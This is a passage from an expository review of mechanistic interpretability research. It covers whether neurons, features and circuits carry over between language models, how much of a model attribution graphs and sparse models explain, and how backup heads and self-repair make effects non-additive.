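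cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb)

where φ is a shift that varies between neurons. The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. However many neurons there are, their inputs therefore vary in only two dimensions and form a disc, as the pizza method predicts. In the supposed clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the picture was nearly identical to the one for the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

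This is strong evidence against the original account of what attention does in the clock network. It concerns only the inputs to the first layer of neurons, so the two networks can still differ in other ways. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depended on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less dependence. They got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The geometry is also different in a network that receives a and b side by side, without adding them first. Its neurons' inputs vary in four dimensions and form a doughnut shape, and the disc is a flattened version of that shape.

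How much the networks agree therefore depends on the level of description. The plan of combining several frequencies seems common, though it may not cover the many networks without circles. The choice of frequencies is largely arbitrary. Knowing the plan is enough to understand roughly how another network adds, but predicting which sums are hard for it requires looking at its particular frequencies.

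### Matching neurons in language models

Language models have no such known right answer, so researchers usually start by looking for components that behave alike. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made the conditions as favourable to finding matches as they could. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

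With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and calculated

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random mixtures

They counted a neuron as universal if this exceeded 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M, an open model from a different family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

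The few universal neurons tend to be easy to understand. Some respond to one letter of the alphabet, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron. Others respond when the previous token contained a comma, or when the text is about medicine. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one thing. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early, and over 80% were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

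If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, two models could have the same features in different mixtures, and few neurons would match. The result therefore doesn't show that 98% of what these models learned is different. Gurnee and colleagues take it as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

They also found a regularity that doesn't depend on matching neurons one to one. In all five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, became common after the network's halfway point. Near the very end, neurons that lower the scores of such sets became more common instead. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. A researcher who had seen this pattern in one model could predict where in another model to look for each kind of neuron,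 but not which individual neurons they would be.

### Matching features

If neurons are the wrong unit, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might provide a better one, but an SAE is also trained from a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed on the activations of a single model. In one case, where the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, although one older type of SAE was more stable across seeds than the current standard.

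The SAEs were all trained on the same language model, so the model can't have caused the differences between their features. This makes comparisons between models hard to interpret, because if SAEs for two models share few features, the models may differ or the SAEs may have divided similar activations differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Features that appear with every random seed are better candidates for something real in the model.

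Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, partly avoid the problem by comparing the relations among features. They paired features from different models whose activations were correlated, and found significant similarities in how the paired features were arranged in each model. This is stronger evidence that the models' overall representations match than that the models share the same individual features, because two correlated features can still be different, like the fur detector and the dog detector.

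### Following circuits across training and scale

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for several simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes acquired each ability, and the kinds of heads behind it, after training on similar amounts of text. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the circuit's overall algorithm stayed the same.

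These models had the same designers and training data, which makes agreement more likely. There was less agreement between model families. Sun and Toneva (2026) report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the Pythia models' circuit for choosing the indirect object is consistent across sizes but differs from the one in GPT-2. They add that larger models' circuits contain more components even when the algorithm is the same, so counting shared parts would be a poor way to compare them.

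Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. It relies on the idea that changing a component outside a model's circuit should leave its algorithm alone. The test has three steps:

1. Make altered versions of each model by changing components that don't belong to the circuit for the task.
2. Measure whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the other model, allowing for a linear transformation.
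3. Repeat this n times in both directions, and count how often the model's own version is closer.

If the count is s, the result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each repetition involves two comparisons. If the models are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and congruity is about 1. If a model's own version always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0. The method therefore tests whether two models differ more than versions of one model do, which is more informative than a similarity score alone.

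The researchers first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The researchers turned each program into 100 transformers with various designs. Congruity was high between transformers that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also detected partial similarity.

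On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families of language models, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with what researchers had found by tracing the circuits by hand. It also suggests that researchers could learn how Pythia 2.8B does this task by studying the far smaller Pythia 160M. Two pairs of models from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

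The method depends on having the right circuit, since altering a component that matters would change the algorithm. Li and Subramani showed that different methods often find different circuits, so the analysis may start from the wrong one. It also has to be repeated for each task, because two models could choose names in the same way but do arithmetic differently.

### When parts appear, and where

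Trott argues that asking in which respects a finding carries over is more useful than asking whether two circuits are the same. He lists five respects and tested two of them, timing in training and depth in the network, on a very simple component called the previous-token head. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token just before the current one at 16 stages of training.

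The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest such head. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply.

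Trott found that where the heads appeared was much less predictable than when they appeared. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and the layer varied even more across model sizes.

Trott admits that these conditions were easy, since he studied one family of models, one set of training data and a component that would be useful to almost any language model. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He presents the study as a minimum test, arguing that findings that didn't generalise here would be unlikely to generalise elsewhere.

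Nobody has a representative sample of language models. Companies and research groups release models for their own reasons, and few publish versions trained from different random seeds or saved at different stages of training. GPT-2 and Pythia are two families of small, fairly old models, so a finding that holds in both doesn't tell us how likely it is to hold in a model chosen at random from those in use today.

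### Do whole representations converge?

Two networks might represent the world in the same way overall even if their individual parts differ. Older studies, mostly of image models, seem to disagree. Gurnee and colleagues cite one that found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights. Another found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but divide them into neurons differently. A third joined parts of different networks with a linear layer, and the combined network worked almost as well. The last two results could both hold even if few neurons match, as in the example of fur and wheels.

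The platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) predicts that representations will converge as models grow and train on more data. Trott's results may be consistent with this, because the timing of previous-token heads was more closely correlated between models of different sizes when both were larger. But timing is only indirect evidence about representations. The share of neurons that were universal was about three times as large in GPT-2 small as in GPT-2 medium, which is evidence against the hypothesis but not a clear refutation. Larger models might have more similar features while spreading them over neurons in more varied ways, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the effect of size an open question.

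*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained with different random seeds. It maps each model's tokens so that they cluster according to the patterns they belong to. The large-scale shape of the maps was strikingly similar across seeds, but one structure related to spacing went through a stage in two of the models that it skipped in the other two. The paper examines only one seed closely and doesn't explain the difference.

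Convergence of this kind would be useful for transferring a feature from one model to another, because a fairly simple transformation could translate between their activations. It would be less useful for predicting behaviour, because two networks can place the same numbers on the same circle and do different things with them, as the adding networks show.

### What is lost if universality fails

According to Olah, universality makes studying a single model more valuable because the work can transfer to others. Without it, researchers would have to start again with every new model, and companies release new models several times a year. Olah and colleagues thought researchers would then need to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year." They compared this to biology in a world where every species had different organelles in its cells.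 Biologists could still study cells, but they would probably do so for only a few species.

If software could easily find the circuits in any new model, it would matter less whether they resembled those in earlier models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest putting more effort into automated methods if universality turns out to be mostly false. Trott replies that researchers would still need to know what makes models alike to make sense of the thousands of circuits such software would find.

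The evidence so far suggests that some findings transfer between models and others don't. Knowing that most models develop previous-token heads early in training helps a researcher decide what to look for and saves a lot of time. The researcher still has to test a given model to learn which head to ablate or how it chooses names. Testing each model this way is reasonable for research, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a proprietary model by studying an open one.

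What researchers learn about the model they study doesn't depend on universality. For example, a correct account of InceptionV1's curve detectors would still be correct if no other network had curve detectors.

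## How much of a model do the understood parts cover?

Researchers understand the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 better than almost any other neurons, but knowing how a model detects curves doesn't explain how it recognises a teapot. To draw conclusions about a whole model, researchers also need to know their coverage, the share of the model that their explanations account for.

It is hard to state coverage as a single number. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A team can split up most of a model, describe some of it and test very little. The common measures also count different things:

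| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Share of components with a label | Whether the labels are right, and how much each component matters |
| Share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction captures | Whether the missing variation affects the output |
| Share of performance that survives when the explanation replaces the original computation | Rare inputs, and whether the replacement works in the same way |
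| Share of prompts with a satisfactory account | How someone chose the prompts, and how much of each answer the account explains |

### Labels are cheap

Software can now give every neuron a label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions that Choi and colleagues generated for the MLP neurons of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron, and Choi and colleagues kept the one that best allowed another model to predict the neuron's activations. Even the best of 20 descriptions can be poor, so having a label is not enough for a neuron to count as covered.

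Even careful researchers can mislabel features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two-digit numbers. After seeing examples from ordinary text, they thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5. When they checked every possible addition problem, they found that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They expected to make worse mistakes with features for refusing requests, where nobody can list every case.

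Counting components also treats them all as equally important. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies networks trained to have mostly zero weights, and counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. That is fair, but if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, someone could claim to understand 99.9% of the weights without examining any of the nonzero ones.

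### What a reconstruction misses

Another approach is to rebuild a model's activations from a list of active features and measure what is missing:

unexplained share = average squared error / variance of the activations

An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoders left the following errors:

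| Model | Features | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The 78% figure does not mean that researchers understand 78% of what Haiku's MLP blocks do, because a feature can help rebuild the activations even if nobody knows what it means. The measure also gives most weight to whatever varies most, but a small variation in the activations can have a large effect on the answer.

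The errors are more worrying than random noise would be because they are concentrated in certain inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. On the scrambled words, almost everything that influenced the refusal was reconstruction error, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. They point out that such text is unlike most of what the transcoder learned from. This failure matters because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

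A larger set of features reduces the error but can make each feature less useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. There wasn't one, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A researcher therefore has to choose between a short list of general features that misses a lot and a long list of narrow ones. (The list also depends partly on the random seed, as it does for SAEs.)

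### Putting the explanation in place of the model

To find out whether the missing variation matters, researchers can run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. They often express the result as a share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the part ablated − original loss)

The percentage of loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, ablating a layer raises it to 10.0, and replacing the layer with the reconstruction gives 2.4. The reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss, mainly because ablating a whole layer raises the loss so much. But the remaining increase of 0.4 is as large as the in-context learning score of the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. It is better to report both the increase and the percentage.

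Ameisen and colleagues used a stricter test. They replaced all the MLP blocks of the small 18-layer research model at once, and its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They sampled the prompts at random from a varied collection but kept only those where the original model was right and less than 80% confident. This removed the easy cases, so agreement on all text could well be higher. The figure does not apply to Haiku, whose reconstruction error was nearly twice as large.

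Replacing every block is hard because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up. A single mistake can make the model's answer wrong even if most of the explanation is right.

A replacement can also match the model's outputs while computing them differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to a corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

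### How to build an attribution graph

Since the replacement model is wrong so often, Ameisen and colleagues don't use it directly to explain an answer. They correct it for one prompt at a time and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that prompt. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, and add the reconstruction error back at every layer and token so that the outputs match exactly.
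3. Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how strongly each item influences each later one.
5. Remove the items and connections with little influence on the answer.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. Suppress groups of features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts the effects.

The third step makes the calculation simple. With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly:

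influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and the weight from it to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 2 to the other's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. The graph also contains the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens and the errors from step 2, which are called error nodes. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past one.

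Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

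The corrected model in step 2 exactly matches the original only on the prompt for which researchers calculated the errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. On any other prompt, the corrections would be wrong.

### How much of an answer a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much influence comes through features rather than errors. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that don't come from errors, with more weight given to nodes that matter more to the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node.

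The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because gaps accumulate along a route. Suppose every item gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, and every route from the prompt to the answer has three steps. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Graphs that use ordinary transcoders for each layer tend to have longer routes. With those transcoders, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

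These scores don't always agree with reconstruction error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several designs of cross-layer transcoder, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design's 452 active features per token, which gave influence more ways to pass through features. A researcher could therefore improve the score by having more features active, even though this makes the graph harder to read.

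Researchers also leave things out on purpose. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default settings reduced the graph to 55 items with a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 items gave 0.87. The simplified diagrams in the two papers contain even less, because they omit necessary but dull features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. The team deliberately didn't measure how much of the answer these diagrams explain. The omissions make the diagrams easier to understand, but the scores for the full graphs don't show how complete the diagrams are.

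### What the graphs leave out

The biggest omission is attention. The method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A graph for this prompt shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that a head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works. Researchers had explained this mechanism in tiny transformers four years earlier.

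Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter B to a feature that responds to the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified the right year. Kamath and colleagues later made some progress in explaining attention patterns. However, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) observe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the results are seldom simple, because the computation is spread across several heads.

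Graphs also show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model wrongly claims to know something, a researcher has to find what switched off the "can't answer" features, which don't appear in the graph. Comparing prompts about a real person and an invented one can reveal them, but only if the researcher already suspects something is missing.

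### Insight on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is useful because most papers describe only their successes. But it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of Haiku, because they chose the prompts themselves, "satisfying" is a matter of judgement, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

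Low coverage makes it hard to interpret a failure to find something. In about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues investigated, they found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ended with it. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

The same ambiguity limits what a safety audit can show. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and that the method would find it a quarter of the time if it existed and would never give a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability becomes

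(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

so the audit has hardly changed anything. If the method would find the mechanism 99% of the time, a clean result would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. These numbers are only an illustration, but Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think that finding no problem with their present method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

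Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring language model features. This makes the method easier for other groups to use, but each prompt still needs its own graph.

### Training a model to be easier to cover

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models that would be easier to explain, instead of looking for better ways to explain ordinary ones. They forced most of the weights in a transformer to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string.

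For each task, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for their tasks.

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a very small part of the model, such as a neuron or one number that an attention head reads or writes. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. This account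 includes no error nodes.

Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of another circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to determine whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. If this account is right, making a nested list very long should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

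But explaining what components do in one task does not fully explain them. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes in the string circuit had other meanings elsewhere in the training data.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

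They suggest two ways around this. One is to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn which motifs to look for in larger models, which would work only if both kinds of model share motifs. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

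### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need special features at all. They looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They scored each circuit by how much of this preference it preserved:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (normal preference − preference with no neurons)

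"No neurons" means every neuron stays at its average activation. About 200 MLP neurons gave a score close to 1, and removing them left almost none of the preference. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, so about 0.04% of them account for nearly all of this behaviour.

Earlier work had found neuron circuits to be much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to where researchers measured the neurons. An MLP block mixes its neurons' activations before writing to the residual stream, and measuring them before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Using relevance patching to choose the neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Because neurons are part of the model itself, this approach also avoids reconstruction error.

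People still have to interpret what this method finds. On the question about Dallas and Austin, it selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, and changing the activations of five of the groups altered the answer. Finding the same steps in a different model, using different units, is impressive. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also hold attention patterns fixed when they calculate influence, so their circuits don't explain attention either.

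We also shouldn't expect a few hundred neurons to cover a broad ability. The sentences about athletes and managers follow a few templates, but Li and Subramani found that on more varied tasks, different examples rely on largely different neurons.

### Why a high average can mislead

If an account of a model correctly predicts its behaviour on 99.9% of ten million queries, it is wrong on 10,000 of them, and we can't tell which from the average. If the mistakes are scattered over harmless questions, the account is excellent. But if 1,000 of the queries are attempts to get help with a serious crime, even an account that is right on 99.99% of all queries could be wrong about every one of those attempts.

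Random testing would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. Testing dangerous queries separately is much more effective, but someone has to think of the right kind of query first. Attackers also look for whatever works, so a rare mistake becomes more common once they find it.

Unlike an average, a good account of a mechanism can suggest which inputs to test. Gao and colleagues tried long lists because they knew that their model averaged over the preceding text. But this only works for the parts of a model that researchers understand, and the scrambled request for malware shows that the gaps can coincide with the inputs that matter most. A mathematical proof would cover every input in a defined range, but none of these methods can meet such a strict standard.

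### The clearest parts come first

Researchers begin with parts that look understandable. Gao and colleagues designed all 20 of their tasks to be simple, then chose three circuits to interpret by hand because those circuits seemed simple. Arora and colleagues chose neurons whose descriptions made sense. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

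This doesn't undermine the individual findings. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model sometimes reasons in two steps, however the researchers found it. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of suppressing them, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But we can't tell from these examples how much of the model is this easy to understand. If 20% of a model's parts are clear and researchers study only those, they could succeed every time and learn nothing about the other 80%.

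Studying only the parts that are easiest to understand may also make a model's parts seem more universal than they are. Gurnee and colleagues compared every neuron in GPT-2 medium with those in other versions of the model and found that few had close counterparts. Those few tended to be easy to understand, so someone who started with the clearest neurons would probably have found counterparts much more often.

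### What a random sample would show

Random sampling would solve this problem with surprisingly few components, which makes it the best case for learning about a whole model from a small share of its parts. If researchers chose 100 components at random and could explain 80 of them, they could be about 95% confident that the share they could explain in the whole model was between 71% and 87%. If they chose 300 and could explain them all, they could be 95% confident that the share was at least 99%. The size of the model makes almost no difference to these figures, just as a poll of a large country doesn't need many more people than a poll of a small one.

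The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as an explanation, and report every failure. They would also need a control, since the annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT saw patterns in arbitrary mixtures of neurons as often as in individual neurons. If a component counted as explained whenever annotators saw a pattern in it, a random sample would give a high figure that didn't measure how much of the model was understood.

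Existing studies do parts of this. Ameisen and colleagues display 50 randomly chosen features from each of their two models, so readers can see typical features as well as the ones in the case studies. They also use a language model to score how interpretable features are, but neither the samples nor the scores establish what role the features play in the model's computation. Gao and colleagues mention that randomly selected nodes in their sparse models seem somewhat interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* goes further: it defines two checks that a weight must pass and reports how often weights pass them. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, which was not true of ordinary models.

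The result of any such study would apply only to the population the researchers sampled. A random sample of a transcoder's features can't show what the transcoder failed to capture. A random sample of neurons avoids that problem but may consist mostly of neurons that rarely affect anything. Researchers could instead sample components in proportion to their influence on the model's answers, or sample prompts and try to explain each answer.

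## Can the behaviour of the whole be worked out from its parts?

In one sense, a model's behaviour can be worked out from its parts, because its weights determine its output and anyone can run it. But running a model gives the output for only one input at a time and requires no understanding of the parts. Explaining every component would help if it let researchers learn how the model behaves on many inputs without trying each one.

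The simplest shortcut would be to measure the effect of each part and add up the results. This works only if the effect of one part doesn't depend on the others.

### When effects don't add up

Two attention heads, A and B, might together produce a behaviour. The table shows how much of it disappears when we remove one or both heads.

| How the heads combine | Without A | Without B | Sum of single effects | Without both |
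|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each does half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of the single effects misses the real effect entirely if either head is enough, and doubles it if both are needed. The discrepancy is called the interaction:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

It is +1 in the first row, −1 in the second and 0 in the third. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They argue that standard methods for finding circuits often detect only part of an OR gate, so the circuits they find omit important mechanisms and vary from one run to the next.

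Finding every interaction between two components means testing every pair. Li and Subramani count each attention head and each MLP block as one component. By that count, a model with 36 layers, each containing 32 heads and an MLP block, has 1,188 components and

1,188 × 1,187 / 2 = 705,078 pairs

Testing heads in pairs isn't enough either. If any one of three heads can do a job, the behaviour disappears only when all three are removed, and this model has about 279 million sets of three. Two heads may also interact on some prompts but not others.

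Most of these interactions may be too small to matter. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters changed the contributions of only a few later layers. But interactions can also distort measurements of single components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that the effect that activation patching attributes to a component partly reflects the state of other components. The part due to other components is negligible if the model responds almost linearly between the original and patched activations, and it grows with the distance between them. Changing the unit of analysis doesn't reliably remove it.

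### Backup heads

The best-known example of parts that can replace one another is in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. When they removed all the mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

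Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads that had the largest direct effect on the answer after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them had already behaved much like mover heads before the removal. The other four had behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally.

This discovery led the team to ask more of a circuit than that it reproduce the model's normal behaviour. They also wanted the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lost the same set of heads, K:

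incompleteness = |margin of the circuit without K − margin of the full model without K|

A complete circuit would have a low mismatch for every possible set K of removed heads. Nobody can check every set, because the number of sets doubles with each head in the circuit. The mismatch was low for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers built up K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found sets with a mismatch equal to 87% of the model's normal margin. Most of these sets had no obvious interpretation. With no heads removed, the circuit reproduced 87% of the normal margin (the matching figures are a coincidence). A circuit that describes the intact model well can therefore still be a poor guide to what happens when parts of the model fail.

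Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, explain why backups are easy to miss. They prove that in an intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing, whichever single-component test a researcher uses. They therefore measure each head's effect twice:

growth = size of the head's effect after removing set S − size of its effect in the intact model

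In the name circuit, S consists of the three main mover heads. A backup head scores high because it starts to matter once they are removed. The change in a head's effect that underlies the score equals the sum of all its interactions with S, including those with several members of S at once, so researchers can measure the total without testing each combination.

With this score, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore depends on removing the right heads first. Someone who already knows part of a circuit can use it to search with much less work, but it doesn't identify which of the many possible sets to start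 with.

### How much gets repaired, and why

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. To find out how common it was, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers while a model completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect (what its own output adds to the answer's score) with how much the score fell when they ablated the layer. In the middle layers, changes elsewhere in the model offset about 70% of the loss. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

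Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token but lowered it less after the ablation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it.

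Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired the other 0.3. This self-repair appeared in models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the network overcorrected and did better without the head.

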